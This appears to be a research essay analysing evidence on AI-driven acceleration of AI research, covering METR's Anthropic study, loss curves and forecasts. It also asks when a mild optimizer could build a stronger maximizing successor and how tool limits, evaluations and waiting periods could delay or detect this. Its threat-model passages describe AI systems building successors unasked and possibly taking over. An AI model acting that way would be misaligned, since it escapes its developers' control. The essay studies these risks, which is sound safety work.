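Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The amount merged per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026 when models could work on their own for longer. Each new ability made output grow faster without causing a sudden jump.

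Thomas Kwa argued in a July 2026 note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies an individual uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. The uplift depends on how much each doubling of code raises an engineer's output. Three doublings give an uplift of 2 if each adds 26%, but only about 1.5 if each adds 15%.

None of these numbers measures the uplift of a whole laboratory. Informal polls on Anthropic's Slack in October 2026 produced uplift estimates as high as twelvefold. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in the earlier example, even a true twelvefold uplift would raise total effort only about 2.3-fold.

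### METR's study of Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal benchmark results and training data and interviewed employees. The work took a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff eleven weeks in the second half of 2026.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and variations in method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

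METR estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic progressed at twice its old pace with AI's help and would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR had no decisive evidence for this split, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. The investigators concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, and that causes unrelated to AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

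The estimate could also be too high because Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks, and because its comparatively slow progress before October 2025 makes any later pace look faster. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

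The public part of the data fits more than one trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and argued that METR had ruled out a jump as the only explanation, but not a jump combined with a steeper slope. In the combined explanation, scores jump when Anthropic introduces its larger Mythos models, then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. Part of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration would then be a one-off gain from a new size of model, but some lasting acceleration would remain.

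Anthropic's latest Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. The threshold is a point on a gradual trend, and nothing in the data changes at exactly twice the old pace.

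METR also found that AI systems had not yet independently carried out major, high-impact tasks in model training. If the 80% figure is even roughly right, AI had sped up a leading laboratory a great deal while no model could do the central work alone. This is what we would expect if Christiano's argument is right, and it is evidence against the premise that systems below a threshold contribute little. It doesn't show how suddenly a single model will acquire the missing skills.

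Bottlenecks have not stopped the acceleration so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists as one of METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues more narrowly that if extra research labour has roughly doubled the pace without a matching increase in computing power, the most extreme views about compute bottlenecks are wrong. Davidson always thought it more plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow research later, and this could still happen.

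### Steps and slopes in capability scores

Public scores go back further than METR's data and cover more companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the following months' scores, and repeated this as they added more data.

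Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. A new way of training and running models can explain both changes in the record up to April 2026. But several other accelerating curves also fitted the individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

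The fourth measure comes from the WeirdML test, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although only about a year of its data predates reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress may have sped up less in the parts of AI research that are hard to check. These three also share some tests and measure similar skills, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than three independent results.

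nostalgebraist's suggestion that reasoning training sped up Anthropic's progress rests on a pattern in the ECI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so each company sped up once. If reasoning models had brought one doubling of the pace and AI-assisted research a second, the leading scores should now be rising four times as fast as at first, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. METR's finding that causes unrelated to AI contributed in late 2025 fits this explanation, but its 80% estimate does not.

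Record scores on Epoch AI's ECI rose in small steps. The record went from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in early March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. Eight models set a new record in that time, and none beat the previous one by more than 2.8 points. The uncertainty in a single score is about as large. GPT-5.2 Pro's range, for example, is 153.0 to 157.2. Across the field as a whole, developers did see intermediate models, though a small gain in a general score could still hide a large gain in a particular skill.

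Steady progress can look like a burst when it is measured by time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. In the new estimates, difficulty is nearly flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a constant rate, its horizon would rise quickly through the flat range and then more slowly.

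There are also too few hard tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update uses both time horizons and the METR Capability Index (MCI), which, like the ECI, shows no break in its trend in early 2026. Because the update covers only public models, it can miss a jump inside a company until the company releases its newest model.

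### What pretraining loss measures

Records of pretraining, the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text, don't depend on anyone writing harder tests. OpenAI published such a record for its models in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss for this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of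 these losses over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text.

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these three models, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Every improvement in what a model knows about code can contribute to these seemingly small gains.

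*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models, which date from 2022 to 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

The bend appears in calendar time, so it doesn't show that any ability suddenly appeared at a particular loss, or that feedback strength rose above 1. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison if the company didn't correct for it. The test text is also small, and Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks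 this is possible but unlikely.

### Explanations for the faster fall

More computing power is one possible cause, since larger training runs lower the loss. But under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose 0.4 of the loss is removable, and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of what remains. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.08, the second by 0.064 and the third by 0.051. To make the loss fall seven times faster by adding compute, OpenAI would have needed its training runs to grow enormously faster. Raschka asked for the same graph with training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

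Anthropic's experience suggests that large gains don't require record-breaking training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says, citing the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, and many used far fewer. That figure doesn't include the computing power used for the experiments behind the models.

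OpenAI could also have been catching up, which gw (2026) calls the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied ideas its human researchers had accumulated, and used computing power for which it had previously lacked a working method. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for one or two larger runs of three to four months each.

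The loss figures fit this account well. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took roughly three and a half years, so it averaged about 0.04 a year, only twice the earlier rate. A long stall followed by a rapid recovery could produce most of the sevenfold difference. Loss had also fallen quickly before AI could help much with research, by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

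Of the possible explanations for the initial bend, AI-driven research matters most to the question of feedback, but the timing suggests it wasn't the main cause. Most of the work on a model that appeared in February or March 2026 was done in 2025 or earlier, with the help of much weaker models. AI could have contributed far more to the models that followed. Pachocki's forecast also suggests that AI wasn't the main cause of the initial bend. He wrote that pretraining might see an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics, so he probably didn't think AI had already caused one in pretraining.

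Anthropic is a useful comparison because it did not have the same stall. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept declining. Anthropic's staff also rely heavily on AI, so if AI-driven research explained all of OpenAI's acceleration, we would expect a similar bend at Anthropic. We can compare the shapes of the curves only roughly because the two companies use different test texts. Still, the weaker bend at Anthropic supports the view that catching up explains a large part of OpenAI's acceleration, while Anthropic's own apparent acceleration suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation.

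Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. One model isn't enough to show whether this is a new trend, but it does confirm that public scores lag behind those of the models companies have in-house.

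### Why loss and capability disagree

Pretraining loss is measured before post-training, so it doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) reports the figures that Anthropic published for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
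| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, AECI rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

This makes loss a weaker warning sign for a mild optimizer's successors. A system could use reinforcement learning to make an existing model much stronger without changing its pretraining loss, so a developer who watched only the loss curve would miss the improvement.

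Loss fell much faster from early 2026, but the ECI and MCI show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes an explanation that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many tokens to work through a problem. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, because the ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly. The balance between the two abilities has changed from one OpenAI model to the next.

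Suppose capability rises by 15 points in one year, with 13 from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction due to pretraining. The next year it rises by another 15 points, with 5 from better use of tokens and 10 from better prediction. Pretraining's contribution has grown fivefold, but overall progress hasn't sped up. METR presents its explanation only as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its research reports. The explanation fits the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, where nearly all the improvement came after pretraining.

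If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's loss curve is weaker evidence about feedback than it first seemed. Feedback depends on the total improvement, because a researcher benefits equally from a model that predicts better and one that reasons better. However, an acceleration can also go undetected on a test that models have nearly mastered. A steady ECI is therefore evidence against a sudden sevenfold acceleration in overall capability, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

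The steady trend doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic either. That estimate concerns a change at one company in October 2025, while the loss comparison concerns a break around February 2026. A company that starts behind can speed up a lot, but it won't change the field's record scores until it takes the lead.

### Telling feedback from a one-off gain

Every explanation so far predicts faster progress for a while, so we can't tell which is right from a faster pace alone. The invented figures in this table show progress in successive periods, with staff and computing power held fixed and other influences left out.

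| Cause of the acceleration | Before | First period after | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A lasting better method | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Self-sustaining feedback | 10 | 20 | 26 | 34 |

The rows differ only from the second period onwards. OpenAI's data cover about nine months after the bend. Training runs take three to four months, so that is enough time for two or three generations of models at most. The company's staff and computing power were also changing during those months.

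Timing can help rule out AI assistance as the cause of an acceleration. If a better model speeds up progress, the speedup should begin roughly when the improvements staff make with it reach the next release. If that takes six months and researchers receive the model in August, it did not cause a speedup in October. Outsiders could apply this test to several companies at once if they knew when each model entered internal use as well as when it was released publicly. They could also check whether companies that used AI more heavily sped up more, after accounting for reasoning training and larger training runs.

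Better still, a company could run an experiment that randomly assigns research teams to its newest model or the previous one for a few months, gives them the same computing power, and compares the improvements they find. That would measure how much one step in capability adds to research, the quantity behind the 15% figure discussed earlier. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. A rising share would show that AI is automating more research, although the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself.

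Davidson adds that a sceptic about AI's role can't dismiss the acceleration. If AI did not supply extra research labour, the same effort must have produced more improvement than expected, which makes the link from research effort to better models look stronger. This reasoning holds if the acceleration came from a lasting new method, such as reinforcement learning, which may have plenty of easy gains left, but not if it came from a company catching up, because a company can apply two years of stored ideas only once.

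None of these tests would settle what a mild optimizer could build by itself. To find out, evaluators could give successive models the same budget and public tools, forbid human help, and count how often each one trains a model stronger than itself. Success rates of 0%, 3%, 10% and 30% would mean that the ability was growing gradually, and researchers could study several partly capable models. A jump from 0% to 90% between two releases would be a sharp threshold in ability, even if the ECI had risen by its usual two or three points.

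## How long a mild system stays unable to build a stronger successor

A mild optimizer can become able to build a stronger successor without changing, because the tools, computers and published methods around it improve even if its developers leave its weights fixed. A system that developers keep retraining benefits from the same improvements and also becomes more skilled. How long the inability lasts therefore depends on whether developers keep retraining the system and on whether the ability arrives suddenly or gradually.

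### Fixed and retrained systems

Building a stronger successor gets easier every year, even for a system that doesn't improve. Suppose that training a model as capable as the system costs $100 million today. If the computing power needed for a given level of capability keeps falling to a third each year, training an equally capable model will cost about $1.2 million in four years, even if chips don't get cheaper. The system will be no better at research than before, but its successor will only have to beat an outdated model. If someone openly releases a stronger model, the system could skip most of the work and modify that model to pursue an objective as far as possible.

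In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts an AI system that people could tell to "Make a better version of yourself" and that would do so on its own. To delegate building a stronger successor, a fixed mild optimizer with access to such a system would need only enough skill to send that instruction.

Developers can also slow this down by keeping the system's surroundings the same. With the same tools, no internet access and a small computing budget, a fixed system remains about as unable to build a stronger successor as it was on its first day. But it would fall further behind other AI systems, which would give its owners more and more reason to relax the limits or retrain it.

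Retraining can make a system more likely both to try building a successor and to succeed. A quantilizer's base distribution often imitates human staff, and staff at AI companies are handing over more of their research to models. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A base distribution built from the August records would contain many more plans to have an AI develop the next model than one built from the March records.

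### How much warning each picture allows

If there is a sharp competence threshold, a company could use a system below it for years with almost no risk that the system would build a stronger successor, even if its mildness turned out to be badly designed. But tests of that system would reveal little about the next one. If a model fails in all of 100 attempts to build a successor, its true success rate is probably below 3%. The next model could still succeed in 90% of its attempts. A fixed system could cross the threshold just as suddenly if it lacked only one tool and someone then published that tool.

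If AI systems contribute gradually, the protection starts to weaken much earlier, because a mild optimizer can help people build a stronger successor long before it could build one alone. Developers can at least watch this happen. For example, Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce research results in about 20% of cases on one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later. Following a published recipe for training a model takes much the same skill. Anyone tracking the scores had more than a year to prepare, although they still had to decide at which score to act.

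If there is a feedback threshold but no competence threshold, ability still grows smoothly and developers see the same intermediate stages as in the gradual picture, but each stage is shorter than the one before. A company that needs six months to design and test a new safeguard may have enough time at first and far too little later. The time needed to build each generation limits how quickly the stages can pass, since nobody can use an improvement before it reaches a working model.

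### An illustration with numbers

The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has measured the probabilities it uses.

Suppose that, under the base distribution, one decision in 10,000 is an attempt to build a maximizer stronger than the system itself, and that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The base probability of building such a maximizer is then one in a billion per decision. If attempts stay equally rare but the success rate rises until nearly all of them work, the base probability rises to about one in 10,000. This is a 100,000-fold increase, or about 16.6 doublings.

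For the pace, we can borrow a figure from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and they estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. A doubling of the time horizon need not double the chance of building a successor, but four months is a reasonable value to try. At that pace, the rise takes:

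16.6 × 4 ≈ 66 months, or about 5.5 years

If feedback makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the sixteenth takes only about 25 days, and the whole rise takes:

4 × (1 − 0.9^16.6)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 33 months, or about 2.8 years

In the sudden-jump scenario, the base probability stays at one in a billion for 5.5 years and then rises to one in ten thousand with a single new model or tool.

The quantilizer's guarantee limits its chance of building a maximizer to 1/q times the base probability. With q = 0.01, the limit per decision rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred in all three cases, but it follows a different path in each. The last row of the table assumes that the system makes one relevant decision a month.

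| | Four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until 1% of attempts succeed | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | No such stage |
| Time until nearly all attempts succeed | 5.5 years | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| Time between these two points | 2.2 years | 7 months | None |
| Quantilizer's limit per decision, a year before the end | 1 in 800 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 10 million |
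| Quantilizer's limit for the whole period before the end | About 6% | About 1% | Less than 0.001% |

The 1% mark matters because at that rate evaluators would expect to see about one success in 100 attempts. They couldn't detect the danger by watching the quantilizer's ordinary decisions, since even at the end the base distribution produces a maximizer only once in ten thousand. They have to ask the model to build a successor, count how often it succeeds, and separately estimate how often it would try unasked.

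The sudden-jump case is by far the safest until the jump happens. After that, each monthly decision adds up to 1% risk. If nobody notices the jump for six months, the upper limit on total risk reaches about 6%, as much as the first case accumulates in 5.5 years. With gradual growth, more of the risk comes before the end, but developers have time to act on what they see.

Changing q would not restore the original limit of one in ten million. Raising q from 0.01 to 1 lowers the final limit only from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, and at q = 1 the system imitates the base distribution. To restore the original limit, developers would have to take away tools or computing power, or remove most of the plans for building successors from the base distribution.

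The durations depend heavily on the assumptions. If the base probability is one in a million, the rise takes 2.2 years with constant doubling times and 1.7 years with shrinking ones. If the base probability is one in a billion but each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the rise takes 1.6 years.

Real forecasts have the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model for depending too much on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that assumption alone could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2049 to 2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accept that people strongly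 disagree about this assumption. In August they switched to a method they preferred, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Whether others will have built stronger systems first

If progress is gradual, other people will probably have built strong maximizers before a mild optimizer can build one by accident, so the mild optimizer may seem to add little danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), already describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

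But the risk a mild optimizer adds is negligible only if other people's systems are nearly certain to cause a catastrophe anyway. Suppose those systems have a 50% chance of causing one, and the mild optimizer has an independent 1% chance of building a system that does. The total risk rises from 50% to 50.5%, so the mild optimizer adds half a percentage point instead of a full one. If the risk from others is only 5%, the total rises to 5.95%, an increase of almost a full point.

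Existing AI systems could help contain a new one. If a system unchanged since 2026 builds a slightly stronger successor in 2030, that successor may be far weaker than the AI that companies and governments then use for security. This is reassuring as long as those security systems are under control and someone uses them to watch for the new one. It is much less reassuring if the mild optimizer is one of the strongest models in the world, because nothing stronger would be available to contain its successor.

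The strongest models may also be hard for outsiders to study or use. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. A mild optimizer inside such a company would have the best tools available, while people outside would have to defend themselves with weaker systems.

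The reply also fails if mild optimization succeeds and all the leading developers build only mild systems. There would then be no earlier maximizers, and a mild system could build the first one. So the reply works best for old systems in a world where other developers have been less careful. The reply is weaker still if the threshold is sharp, because a mild optimizer could be the first system of any kind to cross it.

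### When forecasters expect the inability to end

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided about thresholds. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then becomes more autonomous until it can do research. However, one company scientist expected a "bootstrapping level", reached when a model can do things such as evaluate its own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress. Another rejected the "all or nothing view" and expected something "much more gradual".

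People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, in which case any threshold would depend on the ability to check work.

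The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample wasn't random. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic. The questions were about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models, which is much easier than building a successor alone.

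Clark's (2026) forecast is closer to the competence threshold. In *Import AI 455*, he gives a probability of at least 60% that "no-human-involved AI R&D" happens by the end of 2028. He defines this as an AI system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gives 30% by 2027. If that means the end of 2027, the two figures imply a 43% chance that it happens in 2028 if it hasn't already happened.

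Clark's definition doesn't specify how much computing power the system can use. A system that needs all of a company's chips to build its successor would qualify, even if a copy with only one rented computer might remain unable to build one for years. The definition also requires only that a system "could plausibly" build its successor, which is a weaker standard than having done so.

The AI Futures Project made its latest forecast on 10 November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much:

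- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters expect it to arrive in 2027, more likely than not.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

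Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates for Anthropic to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

They then predicted the SAR's arrival in several ways. Extrapolating AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, at its recent rate of improvement gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much work it has automated gives late 2027. They also ran their older model many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, which gave a median arrival of February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than most of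 the other runs had.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on data from the same company. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic was about to go public when METR's report appeared. The filtered model also comes from a group of models that had nearly ruled out the speedup it is now used to explain. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

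Their forecasts have also moved quickly. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave an even chance of an SAR before 2029. By November the whole group thought 2027 likely, for several reasons, the most important being METR's report. The change may be a sensible response to surprising evidence, but new evidence could move the date just as far again.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's long-standing argument for gradual progress therefore doesn't imply that much time remains.

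Older forecasts are less dramatic. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast under various conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they estimated an 18% chance if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They answered before anyone had measured a doubling of the pace at a leading company, so they might well give a higher figure now.

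| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey, August 2025 | Progress more than three times as fast, if AI beats people on month-long research projects | 18% |
| METR model, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
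| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |

None of these events marks exactly when a mild optimizer becomes able to build a stronger successor. An SAR with a leading company's computing power would be past that point, because the company could do all its research without people. Some systems could pass it earlier, for example by improving an existing model instead of competing with the best laboratories. For a leading system that its developers keep retraining, the recent forecasts suggest the inability is more likely to last one or two years than ten. They give no comparable estimate for a fixed system with few resources.

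*When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, notes that experts who disagree about automated AI research also make different assumptions about how such research works. New data may fit both sides' assumptions, so it could be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or rule one out.

### A waiting period between models

Some proposals aim to lengthen the time available instead of predicting it. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei suggested legislation including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He describes such improvement as a spectrum, from companies using models for routine tasks such as filtering data to AI systems each building the next without human involvement or understanding. His proposal aims to prevent the latter extreme by requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new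 model to help build later ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In the Chicago reactor, control rods changed the multiplication factor. A waiting period mainly lengthens the time between generations, so it works more like the delayed neutrons that kept the reactor's growth slow. Feedback strong enough to sustain itself would still do so with a waiting period.

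Adding a wait to each round of research helps most when research has become very fast. Suppose each round multiplies the effect of an extra improvement by 1.2. If a round takes six months, the effect grows by 44% a year, and adding a two-month wait to each round reduces this to about 31%. If a round takes only one month, the effect grows almost ninefold in a year without the wait and only about twofold with it.

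Gould and Bostock tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new model, but it is still fairly short because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In the illustration above, 126 days is about one doubling at the original pace.

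Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the same group's model to estimate that a required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay an SAR by about two months and a TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are highly uncertain and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in small steps might rarely have to wait.

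Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland is more positive about the practice it would provide, and estimates that keeping a 14-day wait throughout the period would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

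For a mild optimizer, the checks that developers make during the wait may matter more than the delay. After a sudden jump in ability, they would have 60 to 90 days to discover that a new model can build a stronger successor, and to test whether it is still mild, before assigning it any such work. But the rule restricts only what companies do with their models, so it wouldn't stop a system from building a successor unasked if its developers had left it the necessary tools and computing power during the wait.
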